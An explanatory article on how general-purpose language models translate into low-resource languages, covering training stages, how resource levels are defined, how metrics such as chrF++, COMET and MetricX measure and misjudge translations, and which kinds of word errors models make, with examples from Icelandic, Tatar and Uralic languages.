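# Translating into low-resource languages: why large general-purpose language models make mistakes and what targeted fine-tuning changes

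## What does it mean to adapt a general language model to a low-resource language?

Until the early 2020s, the leading machine translation systems did nothing but translate. Many people now use general-purpose language models instead, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which also write code, answer questions and summarise documents. These models translate well between English, Spanish, Chinese and other languages that have a great deal of text online, but most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have very little. In those languages, a model may choose the wrong noun, invent a word or translate a figure of speech word for word. Adapting a model to such a language means training it further on text in that language, on translations, or on both, in the hope of reducing these errors.

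### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts the next word of a text by assigning a probability to every word that could follow the ones so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "your" with 0.15. To generate text, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and repeats the calculation. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The model writes a translation in the same way, so an early choice affects all the later ones.

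A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words because English makes up so much of the training text. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, which has twelve words but 27 tokens. "Trägheit" (inertia) alone is split into three.

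The probabilities come from a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, and a "larger" model is one with more of them. A model's name often includes the number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion, and Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025, has 12 billion.

### The stages of training

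*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides the making of a model into two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to answer as people prefer.

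Low-resource languages make up little of the text used in pretraining. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), about half of the Llama 3 pretraining corpus was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% multilingual text. The multilingual portion is about 1.2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, but most of it is presumably in languages with a lot of text online.

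Few developers disclose every stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, did so for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Post-training starts with example answers, moves on to pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the base model took about 47 days to train and post-training took about nine. A model sees nearly all of its training text before post-training, so most of what it knows of a small language comes from that earlier period.

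Instruction training is the part of post-training in which developers continue training the base model on requests paired with suitable responses. This lets users ask the model for a translation. If a user types "Translate the following sentence into Hindi: 'Chop the garlic finely'" (an example from Jurafsky and Martin), the most probable continuation is a Hindi sentence about garlic.

Adapting a general language model means continuing its training from where the original developer stopped, in one or two steps. Continued pretraining teaches the model more of the target languages by training it to predict the next token in large amounts of text in those languages. Fine-tuning is shorter and trains the model on examples of one task, in this case sentences paired with their translations. Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied both steps to Gemma 3 in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual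 Machine Translation*. For continued pretraining, they drew on 4.9 billion sentence pairs, supplemented with monolingual text, and used up to about three billion tokens for each of 46 languages. For fine-tuning, they used about 264,000 sentence pairs in total.

"Untuned" is therefore slightly misleading. The developer of the untuned model in a typical comparison has already trained it to follow instructions, and it will translate on request, but it has had no extra training for translation or for the language in question. Gemma 3 as Google released it is untuned in this sense. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's translation researchers trained Gemma 3 further on translations to produce TranslateGemma. Because TranslateGemma starts from Gemma 3 and comes in the same sizes, a difference between their translations at a given size probably comes from the extra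 training.

Most controlled comparisons use Gemma 3 or Llama 3, since anyone can download their parameters and train them further. Both are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and results for them may not hold for newer systems.

### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training, and especially little parallel text (sentences paired with their translations in another language). It can still have many speakers. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with about 18 million. Wikipedia had some 2 million articles in Dutch at the time and 5,500 in Somali. Two large catalogues of language data listed 69 items for Dutch and two for Somali. A language can also have fewer speakers without being low-resource. *Contextualising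 Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) gives Finnish and Skolt Sami, an endangered language, as examples.

The cutoff for calling a language low-resource is partly a matter of judgment. Joshi and colleagues sorted roughly 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets (collections that people have annotated for some task) listed in data catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which they used as a proxy for ordinary text. The classes range from 0, for languages with almost no data, to 5, for those with the most.

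| Class | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Vietnamese, Dutch | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

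These classes date from 2020 and describe language technology in general. For translation, the amount of parallel text is more relevant. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project that covers more than 1,600 languages, classifies languages by their number of parallel documents, most of which are single sentences. A language with more than 50 million is high-resource, one with 1 million to 50 million is mid-resource, one with 40,000 to 1 million is low-resource, one with 1,000 to 40,000 is extremely low-resource, and one with fewer than 1,000 is zero-resource.

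Some evidence supports these boundaries. When Alastruey and colleagues plotted translation quality against the amount of parallel text, they saw a clear shift at about 1 million documents and another at about 40,000. A language with a Bible translation and one other source has roughly the lower amount. In *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2024) point out that the Bible makes up most of the parallel text for many languages. That text therefore covers a narrow range of subjects and leaves out modern objects such as refrigerators.

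However, the document counts predict translation quality only roughly. Alastruey and colleagues found that their model translated some languages with fewer than 1,000 documents well, probably because these closely resemble a better-documented language. More rarely, it translated a language with over a million documents badly. The researchers suspect poor or narrow data in some of these cases and a rare script that the tokenizer splits badly in others. Sometimes the count is wrong because texts are mislabeled. For example, a text in an Arabic dialect may carry only the general code for Arabic and so be counted under the wrong language.

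Other studies use the term more loosely. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) classes Persian, Tamil and Egyptian Arabic as low-resource. Shang and colleagues include Persian and Tamil among the 46 languages they describe as widely spoken. A finding about "low-resource languages" can therefore concern a language with tens of millions of speakers and its own newspapers, or one with a Bible and a word list.

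### Systems that only translate

Before general-purpose models became good at translation, the most ambitious attempt to serve small languages was NLLB-200, a family of translation-only models from Meta. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes the models, which cover 202 languages and range from 600 million to 54.5 billion parameters. Each model is an encoder-decoder. The encoder converts the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent it, and the decoder writes the translation from them token by token. Llama, GPT and Claude have only a decoder, which continues a text that begins with the source sentence and the request to translate it. NLLB-200 cannot follow requests, such as to answer a question about the sentence or make the translation more polite.

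NLLB-200 is now mainly a point of comparison. Shang and colleagues put eight example translations in the prompt of an untuned Gemma 3 12B and compared its output with that of the largest NLLB-200. Averaged over their 46 languages, Gemma 3 did slightly better, scoring 88.7 against 87.9 for translation from English on COMET, a learned metric that predicts human judgements. But that list favours languages with plenty of text, and it leaves out Somali and every other African language except Arabic.

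### Into a language and out of it

The direction of translation matters as much as the choice of language. To translate from Somali into English, a model has to understand Somali, but it writes in English, which it has seen in enormous quantity. To translate into Somali, it has to write Somali, which is harder, just as many people find a foreign language harder to write than to read.

Models can often interpret a low-resource language through what they have learned from other languages, yet fail to write it reliably. Alastruey and colleagues call this the generation bottleneck. Even their own specialised system shows signs of usable translation from about 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. The gap also appears in languages with more training data, at least for small models. In tests by Shang and colleagues, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 84.2 on COMET when translating into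 English and 76.9 when translating from English into the other languages. With 12 billion parameters the two scores were almost equal, though translation into English still scored higher on a cruder measure that counts overlap with a human translation. Scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, so the size of any gap is uncertain.

### Content words and idioms

Many of the errors that matter most to a reader are in content words, the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry a sentence's meaning. In "The farmer sold the goat at the market", the content words are "farmer", "sold", "goat" and "market". "The" and "at" are grammatical words, which give the sentence its structure. A translation that says "sheep" instead of "goat" is wrong but may still be grammatical, and a reader who cannot check the original has no way to notice the mistake.

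An idiom is a fixed expression whose meaning does not follow from its separate words. "He kicked the bucket" usually means that he died, but most foreign readers would not understand that from a word-for-word translation. The phrase can also be meant literally. Almheiri and colleagues had native speakers collect 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects, and found that on average 80% also had a literal reading. Translating an idiom therefore requires knowing the expression and judging from context which sense the speaker intends.

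### The puzzle of size

Models with more parameters usually perform better. Jurafsky and Martin name model size as one of the main influences on performance, along with the amount of training text and computation. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* shows the effect on translation using MetricX, an automatic estimate of error in which lower is better. Averaged over 55 language pairs, untuned Gemma 3 scored 6.97 with 4 billion parameters, 4.86 with 12 billion and 4.04 with 27 billion.

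Yet TranslateGemma with 12 billion parameters scored 3.60, better than the untuned model more than twice its size. Professional translators, however, judged the smaller tuned model worse than the larger untuned one in seven of ten language pairs, and about equal to it for English into Swahili and English into Marathi. Alastruey and colleagues report that translation models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general-purpose model with 70 billion.

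Model size alone does not prevent these mistakes. A model with 70 billion parameters can explain in fluent English what goats eat and how to keep them, but it can still write the name of the wrong animal when translating "goat" into a language with little available text.

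## How are translation errors measured, and when do the scores mislead?

The most reliable way to judge a translation is to ask someone who knows both languages well. Such people are expensive to hire and, for many low-resource languages, hard to find. Researchers therefore rely mostly on automatic metrics, which are programs that score each translation. Some metrics measure how closely the text matches a human translation of the same sentence, known as the reference. Others are neural networks that predict the score a human judge would give. Both kinds can give a good score to a translation with the wrong noun.

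### Counting shared letters and words

Maja Popović introduced chrF, which compares a translation with its reference character by character, in 2015. A later version, chrF++, compares words as well. The program ignores spaces and cuts both texts into all their overlapping strings of one character, two characters and so on up to six, then into single words and pairs of words. For each of these eight kinds of unit, it calculates two fractions. Precision is the share of the translation's units that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's units that also occur in the translation. Averaging the eight precisions gives P, averaging the eight recalls gives R, and the score is:

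chrF++ = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The constant β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. It is normally 2, so the formula becomes 100 × 5PR / (4P + R). A translation identical to the reference scores 100.

Suppose the reference is "One of the cucumbers grew bigger" and a model writes "One of the tomatoes grew bigger". Leaving out the full stops, the counts are:

| Unit | Shared | In the translation | In the reference |
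|---|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 21 | 26 | 27 |
| 2 characters | 17 | 25 | 26 |
| 3 characters | 15 | 24 | 25 |
| 4 characters | 13 | 23 | 24 |
| 5 characters | 11 | 22 | 23 |
| 6 characters | 9 | 21 | 22 |
| 1 word | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 words | 3 | 5 | 5 |

P is 0.630 and R is 0.612, so the score is 61.5. If another model writes "One cucumber became larger", that translation keeps nearly all of the meaning but shares fewer words and letters with the reference. It scores only 29.8, about half the score of the translation that names the wrong vegetable.

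A score of 61.5 would not look unusual either. Alastruey and colleagues report that the strongest systems average around 65 when translating from high-resource languages into English on BOUQuET, the test set Meta built for Omnilingual MT.

### Predicting a human judgement

COMET is designed to compare meanings instead of spellings. The thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes how it works. A multilingual encoder turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar. Another part of the network turns the three lists into a single score. The network learns to do this from translations that people have rated. COMET should therefore treat "larger" and "bigger" as nearly the same, which chrF++ cannot do.

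MetricX also learns from human ratings, but it predicts the number of points a translation would lose for its errors. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The first uses ratings from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts, for nearly 50 language pairs. The second adds more detailed error counts by professional translators. The developers also include artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the source, because real examples are rare in the data. Earlier versions of MetricX gave scores from 0 to 25, but MetricX-25 has no upper limit because a long passage can contain any number of errors.

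Both metrics depend on which languages have human-rated translations. The professional error counts available to Juraska and colleagues cover only seven language pairs: English into German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, Hebrew and Chinese into English, and Japanese into Chinese. None involves a low-resource language. When MetricX scores a translation into Marathi, it applies what it learned about errors in other languages.

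### How people mark errors

The professional error counts follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A translator compares the translation with the source, marks each error, and gives it a category and a severity. A minor error generally adds 1 penalty point and a major one adds 5, and the total is the score. Writing "tomatoes" for "cucumbers" would presumably be a major error, equal to five slightly awkward phrases. Because the points add up, longer passages tend to score worse, so results from tests with passages of different lengths are not comparable.

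MQM requires trained annotators, and Alastruey and colleagues judged that they could not find enough for all the languages they wanted to cover. They chose a simpler scale from 1 to 5, adapted from one in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022). Raters give a 1 if the translation has little in common with the source, is unreadable or is still in the source language. They give a 2 if the texts share some details but differ in something important about the main subject, verb or object. For example, "Flight to London" translated as "Flight from London" is a 2. A 3 means that only unimportant details differ. A 4 means that the texts have the same meaning but differ in style, emphasis or connotation, and a 5 means that they don't differ in these ways either. Alastruey and colleagues added rules for register, such as addressing a stranger too casually,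 and for sentences that make sense alone but not in their paragraph.

Three people rate each sentence, and the middle rating is used as the score. In a comparison over 14 translation directions, raters agreed more closely on this scale than on a simplified form of MQM, with average agreement of 0.80 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This scale does, however, give less detail about what went wrong.

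### Cucumbers and tomatoes

Automatic metrics can overrate a translation whose only mistake is in the key word. Alastruey and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings for translation between Swedish and English and between Italian and Romanian. They often found that a metric scored such a sentence much higher than people did, because almost everything else was right. One system translated "En av gurkorna växte sig större", which is about cucumbers, as "One of the tomatoes grew bigger." Under the rating guidelines this deserves a 2 out of 5, but the automatic scores were not correspondingly low. Swedish has plenty of text online, so the example shows a weakness of the metrics rather than a problem of low-resource translation. But a model that is weak in a language will make this kind of mistake more often.

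The metrics also tended to score literal translations higher, even where a good translator would depart from the original wording. This is a particular problem for idioms.

Even when an error lowers a sentence's score, averaging hides most of the drop. The wrong vegetable lowered the chrF++ score by 38 points. If ten sentences in a test of 1,000 each lost that much, the average would fall by about 0.4 points, and a single wrong word lowers the score less in longer sentences. The organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs shared evaluations, warn that serious flaws can get "hidden in the average" when fluent, seemingly perfect translations surround them. They invite researchers to submit sets of sentences that each test one specific problem.

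Another remedy is to average ratings in a way that gives low ones more influence. Alastruey and colleagues use a harmonic mean to combine the human ratings of the sentences in a paragraph. If three sentences are rated 5 and one is rated 2, the ordinary average is 4.25, but the harmonic mean is 3.64.

### Agreement with speakers of low-resource languages

Alastruey and colleagues collected human ratings for 161 translation directions to find out how far the metrics can be trusted outside the major languages. They then calculated how closely each metric's ranking of the translations matched the raters'. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table covers 144 of these directions and gives the best result for each metric. xCOMET is a later relative of COMET, and BLASER 3 is Meta's own learned metric. "High" means high-resource by the project's own definition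 and "lower" means everything else, so the second group includes many languages with a fair amount of text.

| Metric | High to high | Lower to high | High to lower | Lower to lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 0.418 | 0.430 | 0.424 | 0.389 |
| xCOMET | 0.601 | 0.559 | 0.447 | 0.385 |
| MetricX | 0.599 | 0.549 | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| BLASER 3 | 0.619 | 0.575 | 0.470 | 0.489 |

Between high-resource languages, the learned metrics are far better than chrF++. Most of that advantage disappears when the target language has less text, and between two lower-resource languages xCOMET does no better than chrF++. BLASER 3 performs best in every group, though some of its training data came from the same rating project.

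*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports tests of metrics on 16 language pairs, including English into Bhojpuri and Maasai. For the 14 pairs with references, the organisers measured how often a metric ranked translations of the same passage in the same order as a human judge. chrF scored 0.554, COMET 0.539 and MetricX-25 0.530. Trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX had done better in earlier years. The organisers suspect that harder, longer passages and a wider range of languages contributed, but they have no firm explanation. General-purpose models did worse on single passages. GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 when asked to grade the translations, though it was among the best at judging which translation system was better overall. A metric can therefore be good enough to choose between two systems but a poor guide to whether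 a particular sentence is right.

The evidence is mixed. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) compares metrics with human judgements of translations between Esperanto and Spanish. MetricX and COMET agreed best with the judges, and chrF++ agreed less well, although neither learned metric had been trained on rated Esperanto translations. Esperanto takes most of its vocabulary from European languages, which may have helped the learned metrics. For a language with no well-documented relatives, the WMT and Omnilingual MT results are probably a better guide.

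Another way to test a metric is to give it translations with known errors. For *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues built pairs of translations that differ in one respect, with errors that matter to scholars. Every metric they tested missed some kinds of error, and MetricX-24 did best overall. Other researchers are working on metrics for particular regions. *SSA-COMET* (2025), for example, deals with under-resourced African languages.

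These limits affect some headline figures for language coverage. The claim that Omnilingual MT can translate into about 1,200 languages is based on automatic scores being better than those for random output. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that none of their metrics can properly assess grammar or naturalness in the smallest languages, so they cannot say how many of these languages have translations good enough to use. For translation into English, they used MetricX to predict human ratings, and the larger of their Llama-based models scored above 2.5 out of 5 for about 440 languages. A score of 2.5 is roughly the point at which most sentences keep their core meaning.

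### Fluent text in the wrong language

A model trained on little text in a language sometimes translates into a related one instead. It may write Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian Arabic, for example. Such a translation may be useless to a reader who needed the requested language, but learned metrics often give it a good score, even when they compare it with a reference in the correct language.

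*ACES* (2022), a collection of difficult cases for translation metrics, suggests a likely reason why metrics miss translations in the wrong language. Most multilingual encoders take sentences without language labels and are designed to place those with similar meanings close together, whatever their language. A Catalan translation may therefore look very similar to a Spanish reference. If a metric's input contains only the source and the translation, nothing in it identifies the language the user wanted. MetricX-25 addresses this by adding the names of both languages to its input.

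Alastruey and colleagues correct for the problem from outside. They run each translation through GlotLID, a program that identifies languages, and multiply the metric's score by GlotLID's confidence that the text is in the requested language. Since a low MetricX score is good, they first convert it to a scale on which 1 is best:

adjusted MetricX = (1 − √(MetricX / 25)) × confidence

A MetricX score of 4, which looks excellent, becomes 0.6 on the new scale. If GlotLID's confidence that the translation is in the right language is only 5%, the final score is 0.03.

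The correction improved every metric that works without a reference. Agreement with human raters rose from 0.370 to 0.419 for MetricX and from 0.316 to 0.391 for xCOMET. The correction made chrF++ slightly worse, probably because text in the wrong language already shares few letters and words with the reference. The correction depends on a program that can recognise the language, and very similar languages or dialects are likely to be the hardest to tell apart.

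### Training a model to raise its score

Developers also use metrics to train translation models, which makes the scores less trustworthy as a test. To make TranslateGemma, Google's researchers generated 128 versions of each synthetic training translation, used MetricX-24 to select the best, and later used its score as one of the rewards in reinforcement learning. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the resulting models beat untuned Gemma 3 on MetricX in all 55 language pairs tested. When professional translators used MQM to compare the 27-billion-parameter versions of both models, TranslateGemma was better in seven of ten pairs, about equal in two and worse in one.

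The two tests used different texts and languages, so the gap between their results does not measure how much the training inflated the scores. Scores on COMET, which was not among the rewards, also improved on ordinary text. In a smaller test on text in photographs, though, the 12-billion-parameter model's MetricX score improved from 2.33 to 2.08 while its COMET score worsened from 74.9 to 72.8.

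Lavie and colleagues compared metric scores with human rankings for the systems in the 2025 WMT evaluation, some of which developers had tuned to do well on metrics. With all systems included, COMET's agreement with the human rankings was 0.709. On a selection that apparently leaves out the tuned systems, it rose to 0.770, while the figure for chrF hardly changed. A gain on a metric is therefore stronger evidence when the developers did not use that metric, or a similar one, in training, though human judgement is stronger evidence than either.

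### Tests translated by a related model

The wording of a test can favour one model over another even if none of the questions appeared in training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found this while training models to reason in Greek. They had only 250 mathematics questions that people had translated into Greek, so they added 1,095 that a commercial language model had translated from the same English collection. A model from the same family had also written much of their training data. They scored the models on whether the answers were correct, so this was a test of mathematics rather than translation.

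The untuned model, from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 series, got 95.6% of the human-translated questions right but only 90.7% of the machine-translated ones. All three tuned versions did slightly better on the machine-translated questions:

| Model | Human-translated | Machine-translated |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| Tuned on a selection of reasoning examples | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Tuned on all reasoning examples | 93.6 | 95.3 |
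| Tuned on reasoning, then on mixed examples | 87.6 | 90.4 |

The untuned model scores highest on the human translations, but two of the tuned models beat it by more than four points on the machine translations. The two sets contain different questions, but a difference in difficulty should have moved all the models' scores in the same direction. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the tuned models had adapted to the Greek of the model family that generated both their training data and the machine-translated test. The usual check for leaked test questions, a search for shared strings of words, would not detect this because the questions themselves were new.

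The same bias could affect a translation test. TranslateGemma was trained partly on Gemini's translations, so a test that used Gemini's translations as references would probably favour it. WMT avoids this problem by paying professionals to translate from scratch. Doing this for a whole test may be too expensive in a low-resource language, but 250 human-translated questions were enough to expose the bias in the Greek study.

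## Which ordinary words do general models get wrong?

General models get everyday nouns, verbs and adjectives wrong as well as technical terms. A model may use a real word with the wrong meaning, borrow one from a related language, make one up or leave one untranslated. It may also change a name or number, or add or drop a detail. Most published examples of wrong words come from studies in which a linguist reads a model's translations one by one, or from reviews of test questions that a model translated and nobody had checked.

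### Kinds of error

When a model gets a word wrong, it often picks another word from the same field. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the tests that developers use to evaluate models in Icelandic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, produced two of these tests by translating the same set of American school science questions. In one version, it translated "protist", a kind of simple organism, as *mótefni*, which means "antibody".

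General models can mistranslate even everyday words such as "father". In *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt*, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested translation into English from Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt, four endangered languages of Russia. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B translated an Erzya sentence that means "Father began to laugh" as "The aunt laughed", even though its prompt included dictionary entries for the Erzya words.

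Models can also mistranslate English words that have two meanings. In an Icelandic reading test, one answer option in a list of places is *kalkúnn*, the bird, where the English has Turkey, the country. The test's creators reported that people had translated it, but Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation.

Invented words can look convincing. In the other version of the science question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated "bi-flagellate" as *tvíflagella*, which is not an Icelandic word, instead of the correct *tvísvipa*. For a separate dataset of job titles, the same model translated "prompter", the person who whispers forgotten lines to actors, as *puntari*. This is not a word either, but it has the same ending as real Icelandic job titles such as *kennari*, "teacher".

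Sometimes a model copies a word instead of translating it. The Icelandic translation with "antibody" left "bi-flagellate autotroph" in English, which an Icelandic reader would notice. A copied word is harder to spot when it looks like a name. Qwen3.8-27B translated a Komi-Zyrian exclamation meaning "My beloved!", addressed to a mother, as "Musa!", apparently because the word began with a capital letter.

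Models can also change real names. In the Icelandic version of one science question, Louis Pasteur became Louis Guðmundsson. The developers had probably asked the model to adapt names for Icelandic readers, so it may have followed its instructions too literally. In the translation of a Moksha story, a woman who had worked for all thirty-five years of her life was wrongly described as working hard "in her thirtieth year", again with dictionary entries in the prompt.

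A model can also get every word right and still add or lose information. In one example from *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese translation of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" adds that the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Qwen3.8-27B lost a detail when it reduced "an angry woman's voice" in an Udmurt story to "a woman's voice".

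### Turkish words in Tatar

Tatar is a Turkic language with several million speakers, most of them in Russia. It is related to Turkish, which has far more text online. Khamis (2026), in *Navigating Data Scarcity in Low-Resource English-Tatar Translation using LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested ten untuned models on English-to-Tatar translation for a competition at a translation workshop, without giving them any example translations. The models were Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion), Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

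All the models tested except Llama 3.3 70B had trouble keeping Tatar and Turkish apart. They used Turkish words and word endings in place of Tatar ones, which Khamis calls "Turkic interference". The models also frequently wrote long explanations in English or repeated a single word. It is unclear whether the largest Gemma model mixed the two languages, because the detailed account of the tests lists it among the failures but the summary mentions interference only in the 4B to 12B versions.

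Khamis does not give examples of the mistaken words, count them or report scores for the untuned models, so it is unclear how much of each translation was Turkish. The common Tatar words *et* ("dog") and *it* ("meat") also exist in Turkish, where *et* means "meat" and *it* is a word for "dog". A model that uses a Turkish word by mistake may therefore produce a real Tatar word with a different meaning, which a search for foreign words would miss.

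This is probably because models are trained on much more Turkish than Tatar, so they assign higher probability to Turkish words even when the user has asked for Tatar. Some of the Tatar training text may also be mislabelled. Khamis found Turkish and Russian passages labelled as Tatar in two widely used collections of parallel text.

Major languages have the same problem, though more rarely. Wu and colleagues collected translation failures by four commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including output in Spanish instead of Portuguese and Chinese instead of Japanese. About two-thirds of the failures by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language. Portuguese and Japanese have plenty of training text, so a lack of text cannot be the only cause of interference.

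### Did the larger models do better?

Khamis suggests that 70 billion parameters is a critical threshold for English to Tatar. The Llama results fit this, since the 3B and 8B models failed and the 70B model succeeded. But Khamis tested only one model of that size, and it was newer than the two smaller Llama models, so its training rather than its size may explain its success.

*No One-Size-Fits-All* (Karpov, 2026) reports scores for larger models in what appears to be the same competition. The table shows chrF++ scores for untuned models given no example translations. All five target languages are Turkic. The models translate into Tatar and Chuvash from English, and into the other three from Russian.

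| Into | Gemma 3 27B | MiMo-V2-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 47.33 | 47.54 | 46.88 | not tested |
| Kyrgyz | 43.38 | 46.61 | 44.86 | 45.96 |
| Tatar | 32.22 | 24.47 | 38.04 | 43.66 |
| Bashkir | 6.41 | 39.55 | 41.59 | not tested |
| Chuvash | 4.05 | 1.15 | 22.80 | 23.25 |

In Tatar, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) beat Gemma 3 27B by about six points, but Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (about 309 billion) did worse than Gemma. Both large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. In Bashkir, a very close relative of Tatar, MiMo-V2-Flash beat Gemma by 33 points. Model size cannot explain both results. The amount of training text in each language probably matters at least as much, but these developers do not publish those figures.

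Gemma's score in Tatar is also evidence against severe interference. Tatar normally uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Turkish the Latin one, so a translation in ordinary Turkish would share almost no characters with a Tatar reference and score close to zero. Gemma 3 27B scored 32.22, about the same as the 32.02 that Khamis's Llama model reached after fine-tuning, although on different sentences. Either Gemma was mostly writing Tatar or it was spelling Turkish words in Cyrillic. Karpov also instructed the model, in capital letters, to return only the translation, which may have prevented the English explanations that Khamis saw.

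The evidence that size helps is better within a narrower range of model sizes. *Is Small Language Model the Silver Bullet to Low-Resource Languages Machine Translation?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared translation into English by GPT-4o-mini and several open models with up to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024. The smallest models did much worse when translating from languages such as Luxembourgish, Sinhala and Silesian than from larger related languages. The gap was far smaller for the bigger models.

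### What human annotators found

The most detailed recent count of errors comes from the study of Uralic languages. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen used 68 sentences of literary prose in each of the four languages. An expert linguist compared every translation by Qwen3.8-27B with an English reference and accepted it if it had the same people and events, with nothing important missing or made up. Style did not matter. When the model received only the sentence and a request to translate it, the linguist accepted 13 of 272 translations. Komi-Zyrian had eight of these and Erzya had none. For each of the other 259, the linguist recorded the main error:

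| Main error | Translations |
|---|---|
| Most of the meaning replaced | 183 |
| One action, thing or quality replaced | 36 |
| Important part missing | 19 |
| Wrong person or relationship | 9 |
| Negation or type of statement changed | 6 |
| Detail added | 3 |
| Word left untranslated | 3 |

In most cases, the model wrote a sentence about something else rather than just getting a noun wrong. For example, it translated a Moksha sentence that means "His chin trembled" as "The sun is setting," and an Erzya sentence about a man firing a shotgun as a description of wind and rain.

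When the prompt included dictionary entries and grammatical notes, the number of translations with most of the meaning replaced fell from 183 to 96, but the number with one wrong action, thing or quality rose from 36 to 53. Single-word errors can become more common as translation improves, because a model has to interpret most of a sentence correctly to get only one word wrong. When it can interpret almost none of the sentence, it invents the whole translation.

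The figures come from one linguist, one model and one text. The linguist judged the translations against the English reference, but the versions in the four languages are themselves translations and may differ slightly from it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the rejected details might be correct.

This study cannot show what share of errors are grammatical, because the linguist did not mark grammar. Other studies separate grammatical errors from vocabulary errors, though in less typical material. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) covers two works by Galen, a Roman-period physician who wrote in Greek. It attributes 74.7% of the 265 errors in one text to terminology, mostly drug ingredients, parts of the body and very rare words. In the other, which has fewer technical terms, terminology accounted for 43.5% of 170 errors. The more technical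 text also had a much larger share of critical errors, 21.5% against 2.9%.

For English into Tamil, *When LLMs Struggle* (2025) attributes 26.3% of errors to incorrect terms, 16.8% to entities, such as names, and 14.6% to syntax. The researchers were studying how well language models grade translations and chose the 100 sentences where the model's scores differed most from human raters' scores. The percentages may therefore reflect the errors that a model has most trouble judging. In Icelandic, Ingimundarson and colleagues counted spelling, grammar and vocabulary errors together.

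These studies suggest that wrong words are at least as common as wrong grammar, but none establishes a general ratio. That would require a random sample of ordinary text that an untuned model had translated into a low-resource language.

Even careful error counts are approximate. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared the exact passages that different people marked as errors. Agreement was at most 0.51 on a scale where 1 means they marked the same text. People agreed more often on major errors than on minor ones.

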